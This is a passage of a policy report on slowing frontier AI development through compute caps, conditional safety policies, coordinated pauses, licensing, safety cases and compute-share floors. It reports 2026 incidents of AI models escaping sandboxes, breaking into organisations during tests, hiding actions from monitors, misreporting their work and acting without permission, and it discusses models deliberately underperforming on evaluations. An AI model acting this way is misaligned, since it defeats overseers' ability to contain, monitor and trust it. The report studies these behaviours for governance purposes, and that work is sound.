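A cap on training runs affects algorithmic progress only indirectly. felipecalerof puts the final training run at about 10% of a developer's research and development compute, though this figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes to uses such as experiments and synthetic data, and a company could keep each experiment below the cap. It would also have more reason to look for efficient algorithms, because it could no longer improve its models by making the runs bigger.

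However, some discoveries require large models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) to reason at length would not have worked well, no matter how many experiments researchers ran. A cap on training could therefore also slow algorithmic progress, especially the search for entirely new methods, so simple tables like the one above may exaggerate how fast the cap would weaken.

felipecalerof proposes a longer-lasting restriction, an annual cap on the total compute each company uses for research and development. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their compute use, and a separate limit on individual runs would stop them from using the whole allowance on one giant model. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely.

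This proposal would cover the experiments that a training cap misses, but it would be harder to enforce. A company could record research as work for customers, or split itself into several legal entities, each with its own cap. A limit on each company would also slow only the leaders, so more followers would catch up.

### Progress after training

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. A federal cap could count the compute used for this, as California's threshold does, but it might still miss the compute a large existing model uses to write practice problems and worked solutions for training a smaller one.

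Compute spent when people use a model is even harder to fit into a training cap. OpenAI's o1-mini, mentioned earlier, did well partly because it computed for longer before answering. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that breaks into a certain network, and each attempt is independent. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one works is

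1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

Making many attempts works only when someone can know which one succeeded, and that is easy to tell with a break-in. A company could therefore turn a weak hacking model into a dangerous one without further training. Better software around the model, such as tools that let it run programs and check the results, would help similarly.

The bill's ban on superintelligence and its precursors depends on what a system can do, so it could reach a small model that became dangerous through clever use. But to enforce that ban, officials would also need to test models below the compute threshold, so they would lose the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

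### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithmic improvements at once. AI policy researchers call this an overhang.

Suppose the compute available for a single training run doubles each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The best possible run then becomes six times as effective each year, or 36 times after two years. If a law freezes the size of training runs for those two years, better algorithms alone still make the best permitted run 9 times as effective. When the law lapses, the developer uses its new chips in a three-month run that is 36 times as effective as the original. It finishes that model after 27 months instead of 24 without the law, so the two-year freeze delays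 the model by three months.

The jump may be worse than the short delay suggests. According to felipecalerof, a slowdown is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close enough to the dangerous level for researchers to learn from them but not yet dangerous themselves. If this window lies between 10 and 30 in the example, a developer not subject to the law would take about seven months to pass through it. The paused developer would go from 9 to 36 in a single run and never have a model in the window. The public would also have no chance to get used to models of intermediate strength.

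One remedy is to limit growth in effectiveness throughout the window. If the law let effectiveness only double each year, the developer would take 19 months to go from 10 to 30. Algorithms triple in efficiency each year in this example, so the permitted number of operations would have to fall by a third each year. Felipecalerof describes a cap that rises slowly, which works only if algorithms improve slowly enough.

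The Sanders–Casar bill could avoid a sudden jump in another way. Its pause would end in a system of charters, under which the department could refuse plans for a run far larger than the last one. But this protection would disappear if Congress repealed the law or if the department's leaders approved such runs to make up for lost time. The pressure to do either would increase as the overhang grew, because breaking the limit would bring a larger gain and more companies and countries could afford to break it.

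A long pause might slow the accumulation of chips. If developers can't use more chips for training, they may order fewer, and manufacturers would then learn less from producing them. Chips are also scarce at present, so the industry might use any spare ones to serve customers instead of building up a surplus. Felipecalerof finds it hard to be confident about either effect. Chips that serve customers during a pause would still exist afterwards, and developers could switch them to training.

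The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and considers it more dangerous under an international agreement than under a domestic pause, because an agreement could last for years and then collapse. A domestic pause would probably be shorter, so less unused compute would pile up. The group's plan for an international agreement proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

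Even felipecalerof, who generally opposes pauses, accepts that a complete stop could be right if harm rises abruptly with capability and gives no useful warning, or if society needs so much time to prepare that even slow progress would be too fast. A stop also makes more sense if safety researchers would learn little more from stronger models than from the ones they already have. The sponsors appear to believe something close to the first condition. Sanders compares AI companies to drivers racing toward a cliff, who should brake instead of easing off the gas.

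AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits would be good once AI has fully automated software engineering, which it defines as when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strong limits now, partly because their forecasts differ. Some think this would clearly help, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. They all support trying moderate limits immediately so that governments learn how to run them. Starting early adds more time before full automation than after it, which could be good or bad depending on which period carries more of the risk. Waiting is also risky because by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated programming, developers may already have passed a more dangerous point.

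### Whether rivals abroad would catch up

An American law would not stop China from training larger models. Landes writes that a pause without a parallel agreement could let adversaries gain ground while the underlying risk stayed the same. Trump makes a similar argument, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States is far ahead of China.

Amodei also rejects a pause, although he wants a slower pace. Common Dreams quotes him as writing on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Casar replied the same evening that the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

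The argument about foreign rivals depends on the size of the American lead, which AI Futures Project estimates at about four to eight months. The group estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A halt would deprive them of new American algorithms and stronger models to distil.

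These figures imply that without new American work, China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. They are the group's estimates and could easily be wrong. Chinese companies could still copy existing American models during a pause, so the slowdown might be small until they had nearly caught up. The loss of new American models would probably hurt them most after that, when they would have to make advances on their own.

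A year is still much longer than the delays that developers now accept voluntarily. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could use the year to reduce the danger, and could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. This argument supports a flexible limit better than it supports the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill's pause would end when the department was ready, regardless of China's progress, and only Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence. If the department took 18 months to hire staff and write rules, the estimated one-year lead would be gone six months before the pause ended.

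Racing might not preserve the American lead, however. According to AI Futures Project, American developers cannot yet protect their models against theft by a determined government. If they built a superhuman model quickly, China might steal it soon afterwards and gain the same capability. A country that slowed training while it improved security might therefore have a larger lead when it mattered. This depends on companies using the time to improve security, which a cap on training does not require.

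Being first isn't worth much if the winner can't control what it builds. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushed and won still faced a 50% risk of extinction, compared with 10% if both countries waited. A domestic pause would give up some safety from foreign competition in the hope that China also sees the danger and slows down. AI Futures Project considers this possible, since Chinese leaders also want AI development to be safe. If China did not slow down, the United States would still have gained practice in administering limits that it could later offer as part of an agreement.

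AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down for at most about a year by itself, whereas countries acting together under an agreement could gain years or even decades. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek an international ban on superintelligence, supported by policies such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

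Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington the week the sponsors introduced the bill. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged them to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for basic inspections and safety standards. Trump had told the United Nations days earlier that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either country to training smaller models.

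## Development that may continue only when safety conditions are met

A conditional rule, unlike the Sanders–Casar pause, lets a developer keep working as long as its test results are acceptable and its safeguards are adequate. Frontier developers have written such rules for themselves since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment. The companies also reserved the right to revise these policies as they learned more, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so.

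### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had tests for whether a model had reached it and required safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model reached a level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were.

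Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. The new version relies on published safety plans and risk reports, so it is closer to an effort rule than the old one.

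Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its analysis "The end of voluntary pauses". One objection is that the change removed the pause where it mattered most. A developer with a long lead loses little by stopping, but version 3.0 lets a developer in a close race continue, even though it is under the most pressure to neglect safety.

Gan's model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. In the model, a lab that holds back alone still makes the world safer, but it reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common limit would. However, Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful. If the lab that stops is much more careful than the ones that overtake it, the result could be worse.

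### OpenAI's framework and the "Critical" model

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective training compute. It would first fine-tune the model to bring out those capabilities, then test it with and without safeguards. The commentary approved of making development depend on the results, but its author later withdrew most of the praise because the danger thresholds seemed too high.

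Another early review, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred OpenAI's more frequent tests to Anthropic's, which were due after every fourfold increase in compute. The ability to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt had emerged over a fivefold increase, so a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and it now has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

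On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's highest risk level thus led to tighter controls and a restricted product, but no long halt. The framework is meant to work this way if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

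The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' policies therefore make an exception for competition.

The state laws described earlier allow penalties against a company that breaks its published framework, but they may not cover everything in these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its risk management and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could probably drop some of those practices without violating the document that regulators enforce.

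### What a condition rewards

In the example at the start of the report, a developer could halve the added risk with $1 billion of safety work but would not do so, because the work saved it only $0.25 billion. A conditional rule can change that, even if the developer does not care about the public. Suppose the model would fail its safety test without the work, and each month off the market costs the developer $1 billion. The work then pays for itself if it shortens the wait by more than about 23 days, because 0.75 of a month on the market is worth the missing $0.75 billion.

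A lenient test would end the wait as well, and would cost almost nothing. The developer can set the danger threshold just above what its model can do, or test the model without the tools that would make it more capable. It can also keep trying. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, and the developer repeats the test five times after trivial changes, the chance of at least one pass is

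1 − 0.8^5 = 67%,

assuming that the attempts are independent. None of this requires dishonesty. Testing involves many judgment calls, and the people who make them usually want the model to pass.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes an opposing incentive. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own experience. A competitor for talent could also copy the visible parts of a policy while keeping its thresholds high.

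### Pausing together

Even a developer that tests honestly loses ground if it stops alone. The 2023 proposal *Coordinated Pausing* tries to solve this by making one developer's bad test result stop the others too. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
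3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and stop publishing related research. They would have to avoid releasing the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

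The scheme reduces what a developer loses by failing a test. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, falling a year of full-speed work behind a rival reduced the logarithm of a firm's profit by 0.6, but if both firms lost the year, the reduction was only 0.2 for each. This two-thirds smaller loss gives a developer less reason to hide a dangerous capability. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since it would also stop the leader. Much depends on which models count as similar, which the proposal doesn't specify. It also doesn't set a danger threshold, beyond the guidance that pauses should be rare but no truly dangerous model should be missed.

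The paper describes four versions. The first relies on public pressure, and the second on an agreement among developers. In the third, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

Antitrust law is the main obstacle to the second version. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products, and a joint pause would be such an agreement, even though its purpose is safety. A common auditor might reduce this problem, because developers would not deal with each other directly, but a legal duty to pause would reduce it more.

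The legal risk already affects what people propose. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (September 2026), Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Because of legal concerns, he did not ask for an announcement or a commitment. But a silent pause does little to reassure rivals, who cannot tell whether the company is being careful or is not ready.

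Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that month that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI has since argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing requires both collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. Shared tests would make it harder for any one company to choose easy ones.

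In the nearest thing so far to a coordinated pause, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to press reports summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its unreleased models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, on which two major encryption standards depend. As in the 2023 scheme, the request concerned one dangerous capability and went to more than one developer. But it was only a request, and it did not cover the developers' other research.

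### The slowdowns of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped parts of their work several times without any law requiring it.

| Slowdown | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Safety and security work |
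| Anthropic, August | Apparently, break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Attempts to break the company's own containment, and repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release cancelled | Release of that model | Plans for further training of the same base model |
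| Anthropic, November | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller research projects and safety work |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

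In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

OpenAI's September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of its own AI agents try to escape. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. They also moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

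OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this only on 23 October. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had a real competitive cost.

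OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume. It reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that in a review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

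Three of the five slowdowns followed incidents in which models had already got past their controls. A conditional rule should ideally stop a developer before that happens, based on a test result. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave two reasons for it: the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

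These are also faults that customers would notice. Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will drop a bad product for safety reasons, which is easier than dropping a good one. The gap in its releases was short, since Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on 19 November.

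It is hard to tell how much ground OpenAI lost. According to Ghosts in the Machine, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and almost a fifth below the company's forecast. The delays may have contributed, but so may the weak reception of GPT-6.2 and stronger competition from Anthropic.

Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do more safety and alignment work before training a stronger model. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei says the delay will continue if security is not good enough by January.

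This goes further than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appears to require, but the company was in a good position to wait. It had just released a strong model, Claude Fable 5.2, and raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Amodei also admits that the smaller research projects will partly offset the delay. So Transformer's headline about the end of voluntary pauses was premature, but the pauses so far have been short, and the companies have chosen when to start and end them.

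### Licences and the power to block a model

The law could take this decision away from companies. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. The same year, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted strict rules only for systems more powerful than any existing technology. They worried that regulating weaker systems in the same way would distract from the dangerous ones.

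Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require a qualified outside party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if the risk was unacceptable. In the accompanying essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests.

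Officials with the power to block a model have to justify stopping it, whereas a developer who needs a licence has to justify going ahead. This matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 20 models have unclear results and one of them is dangerous. If officials must demonstrate danger, they might let all 20 through. If each developer must demonstrate safety, all 20 might have to wait, including the 19 harmless ones. A licence is the better choice if the dangerous model could do far more harm than delaying the others would.

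Officials could abuse either power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four risks and adding protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Some critics think Anthropic would benefit too much. UA.News quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused the company in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public.

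The June proposal was mainly about release, so it might not have stopped the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's November principles go further and would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. The law could also forbid companies to train or deploy models above capability levels set by an agency unless suitable safeguards are in place. Amodei prefers this to capping the compute that companies use to develop capabilities. Separately, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research.

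Courts could impose conditions even without a new law. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outside experts approve its safeguards. Mowshowitz is unsure whether the case has merit, but he points out that companies have no antitrust problem if they slow down in response to a lawsuit or a law.

### Asking developers to prove that training is safe

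A regulator that licenses training needs a way to decide whether to grant a license. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For example, an AI developer might argue, with evidence for each claim, that its model cannot escape from a test environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the model in time.

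On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Monitoring software should be able to pause a run automatically and alert a person on call. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines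 cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or public use.

Mowshowitz thinks full compliance would be a great improvement but would still not prove that a sufficiently advanced system was safe, because a list of known dangers can miss the one that matters. He would also count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if safeguards stopped it, because the attempt already shows that the model is misaligned. He wants the board and others to have a veto, in addition to the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist whom OpenAI lists.

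By November, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, practical use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI admits that this slows its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

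In an essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose similar conditions for the whole industry. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model, after pretraining, predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently.

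In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply and agreed that the measure is useful for research, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a developer could stay within the limit while using that stage to make the same model much better at hacking. According to UA.News, OpenAI's plan also does not explain what a government would do or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold too early.

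## Minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers

A rule on how developers divide their compute avoids the weakness that Kaplan saw in a perplexity limit, because every stage of training uses chips. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that American frontier developers devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the AI models that help run them.

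### How the floors would slow development

The minimum share for customers would alone limit all research to 30% of compute, and the minimum for safety research would reserve most of that 30% for safety. AI Futures Project notes that either minimum could slow development by itself if it were high enough. It prefers combining them because developers could keep earning money from their existing models while safety research grew.

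Under these floors, a developer that wants one more chip for capability research needs 14 more for customers and 5 more for published safety work. The rule therefore resembles a steep tax on capability research. A rich developer could afford the extra chips, but it would also have to find customers for 14 of them, perhaps by cutting its prices.

Because the floors are percentages, capability research can keep growing as total compute grows. Suppose a developer uses half its compute for capability research and its total compute doubles every six months. The floors would cut its capability research to a tenth of the present level, but it would return to its present level after 20 months. Without the floors, it would by then be ten times as large as it is now.

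AI Futures Project's model assumes that the minimum shares take effect once AI has fully automated software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so developers effectively have 10% for capability research. In the model, a constant share adds most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain that time later, when the risk is higher and stronger systems can help with safety research.

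It therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the floors. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single number. A developer might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and by reviewing how the developer trained them.

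Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a similar rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a follow-up on the group's blog. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would cause about a year's delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up a more durable policy.

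Developers could also use sales to customers as a cover for research. For example, an outside firm could pay to have a developer's model write practice problems with worked solutions, which the developer could then buy as training data. The developer could also train its next model on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree to do neither.

The minimum share of compute for customers is hardest to meet for companies with few customers. A start-up that only does research would have to launch a product or close. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog asked how the rules would apply to companies such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. A developer with a large business could meet the same minimum with much less disruption.

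### A pause in which customers get everything

The group's simplest option sets the minimum share of compute for customers at 100%. Developers could sell access to their existing models but could not train new frontier models, and any chips they did not need for customers would sit idle. The group sees this as a temporary measure until the government has rules under which training can resume.

This pause would be easier to enforce than the two floors, because auditors would not have to judge what a piece of research was for. It would also cover more than the Sanders–Casar pause, because it would stop small experiments as well as large training runs.

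AI Futures Project points out two weaknesses: companies could generate large amounts of training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models with fewer chips. Safety researchers at these companies would lose their compute too, and as Carlsmith argues, delay is worth little unless the risk falls in the meantime. AI Futures Project would like to set aside some compute for safety during the pause, but auditors would then have to tell safety research from capability research after all.

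### Where the safety compute comes from

A law could also set a minimum share for safety research but not for customers. Whether that slows development depends on which use the developer cuts, capability research or customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a developer that has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If a new law requires 25 units for safety research, the developer has to take 20 units from the other two uses.

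| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Length of the risky period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 | 5 | 45 | 18 months |
| 20 units moved from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 18 months |
| 20 units moved from capability research | 30 | 25 | 45 | 21 months |

The risky period is the same as in Gan's model of competing labs, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Its length in months follows from Gan's formula, which for these values is

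12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(*x*/50)),

where *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research. Cutting *x* from 50 to 30 delays the end by only three months, for two reasons. The pace depends on the square root of the compute, so it falls by 23% at first, not by 40%. Total compute also doubles every six months, so the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later step. With *x* at 10, the effective share under AI Futures Project's floors, the period would last about 28 months.

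Both ways of meeting the law provide the same amount of safety compute. In Gan's model, five times as much safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 62% faster, because half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Moving compute from capability research to safety also gives that knowledge three more months to accumulate.

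If a law sets only a minimum share for safety research, the developer can choose whether to take that compute from customers or from capability research. A developer in a close race would probably take it from customers, as the competing labs in Gan's earlier model did. One that badly needed revenue might cut capability research instead.

Gan also asks what a regulator should choose if it wants to reduce the risk while limiting what customers lose. In the main example, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the risky period. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, the safety share can rise to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%, with no delay.

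The regulator should also take compute from capability research only if customers can't use those chips as soon as that research ends. If they can, every month of delay harms customers a lot, and the regulator should leave capability research's share unchanged. If they can't, delay is less harmful, and the best constant division moves about 9 units from capability research to safety, which lowers the risk to 55% and delays progress by just over a month. The answer changes when customers get about 64% of all compute after the period ends.

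Gan's results need a caveat for Anthropic. According to its 2026 accounts, as Gan reads them, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was capability research, taking compute from capability research would delay the company less than taking it from customers, even when customers could use every freed chip. The spending probably includes other uses too, so counting it all as capability research gives an upper estimate.

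The risk figures depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan did not measure. Gan instead chose a value to fit the AI Futures Project's guess about what a safety regime could achieve, and treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause. The paper also models only one developer, which always follows the rules and faces a deadline instead of a rival.

### Whether to start high or low

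AI Futures Project wants to begin with a safety floor of about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25%. Gan's best rule instead starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reduces the share step by step, reaching 5% halfway through capability development. When all the safety compute is taken from customers, this rule lowers the risk to 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less when models are still weak and compute is scarce.

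The two plans conflict less than they seem to. AI Futures Project would use the low floor to test the rules, ideally before AI automates software engineering. Gan's period begins when that happens. The government could therefore set the floor at 5% now, raise it sharply when Gan's period begins, and lower it later.

For the timing, Gan also assumes that lessons from weak models remain equally useful for stronger ones. If they become less useful, as in Amodei's comparison to studying psychology on bacteria, later research is worth more. In the baseline, the case for starting with a high safety share can reverse only if researchers learn more than about three times as much from a month of safety research at the end of the period as at the beginning.

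### Safety research that also makes models stronger

An auditor who checks whether a company uses the required share of compute for safety research has to decide which work counts. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it less likely to give harmful advice and more useful to customers. AI Futures Project expects that most research will be a mixture of safety and capability work, and that the company will always know more than the regulator about the purpose of the research.

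It proposes making developers publish the research they do with their safety compute, instead of asking auditors to classify it. A company that used this compute to find a faster way of training models would have to give the method to its competitors, who would share the benefit without paying for the research. Outsiders could also spot the worst violations by reading the results. Alternatively, a developer could donate the compute to independent safety organisations.

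This deterrent may be weaker than it looks. The law would require the company to use that compute for published work anyway, so the company would choose whichever published project helped it most. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared progress was still worth a third as much to each firm as secret progress, and some companies might prefer that to safety research that earned them nothing. Publishing this progress would also help foreign developers, who could read the results for free. AI Futures Project favors publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but it is more hesitant about the United States doing so alone.

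Publication can also make the safety research worse. A company that has to publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, because the published code could show rivals how it builds its products. Researchers would then test their ideas on older or simpler systems and might miss problems that appear only in the newest ones. Some results would also be dangerous to publish, such as prompts that get a model to explain how to make a biological weapon.

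Under the group's compromise, companies would publish all results and most code, except for details approved in advance, such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for permission to keep more secret in a particular case. The auditor would see the full records and make sure the company still published anything that advanced capability. The minimum share would start at 5% of compute because little harm would follow even if companies used all of it for capability research. Officials would raise it once the research was advancing safety more than capability.

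A company could instead keep the research private, while auditors check that it concerns safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using the discoveries in its main models. The government would adjust the floor according to those gains. AI Futures Project considers this a serious alternative. It would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

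Larsen and Dean instead count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and cap the total. In their illustration, capability work falls from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research from 4% to 11%. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by giving capability research a safety purpose. However, safety research that also improves the product must compete with training runs for compute under the cap, so companies might drop it even when it is the most useful safety work they could do.

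### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

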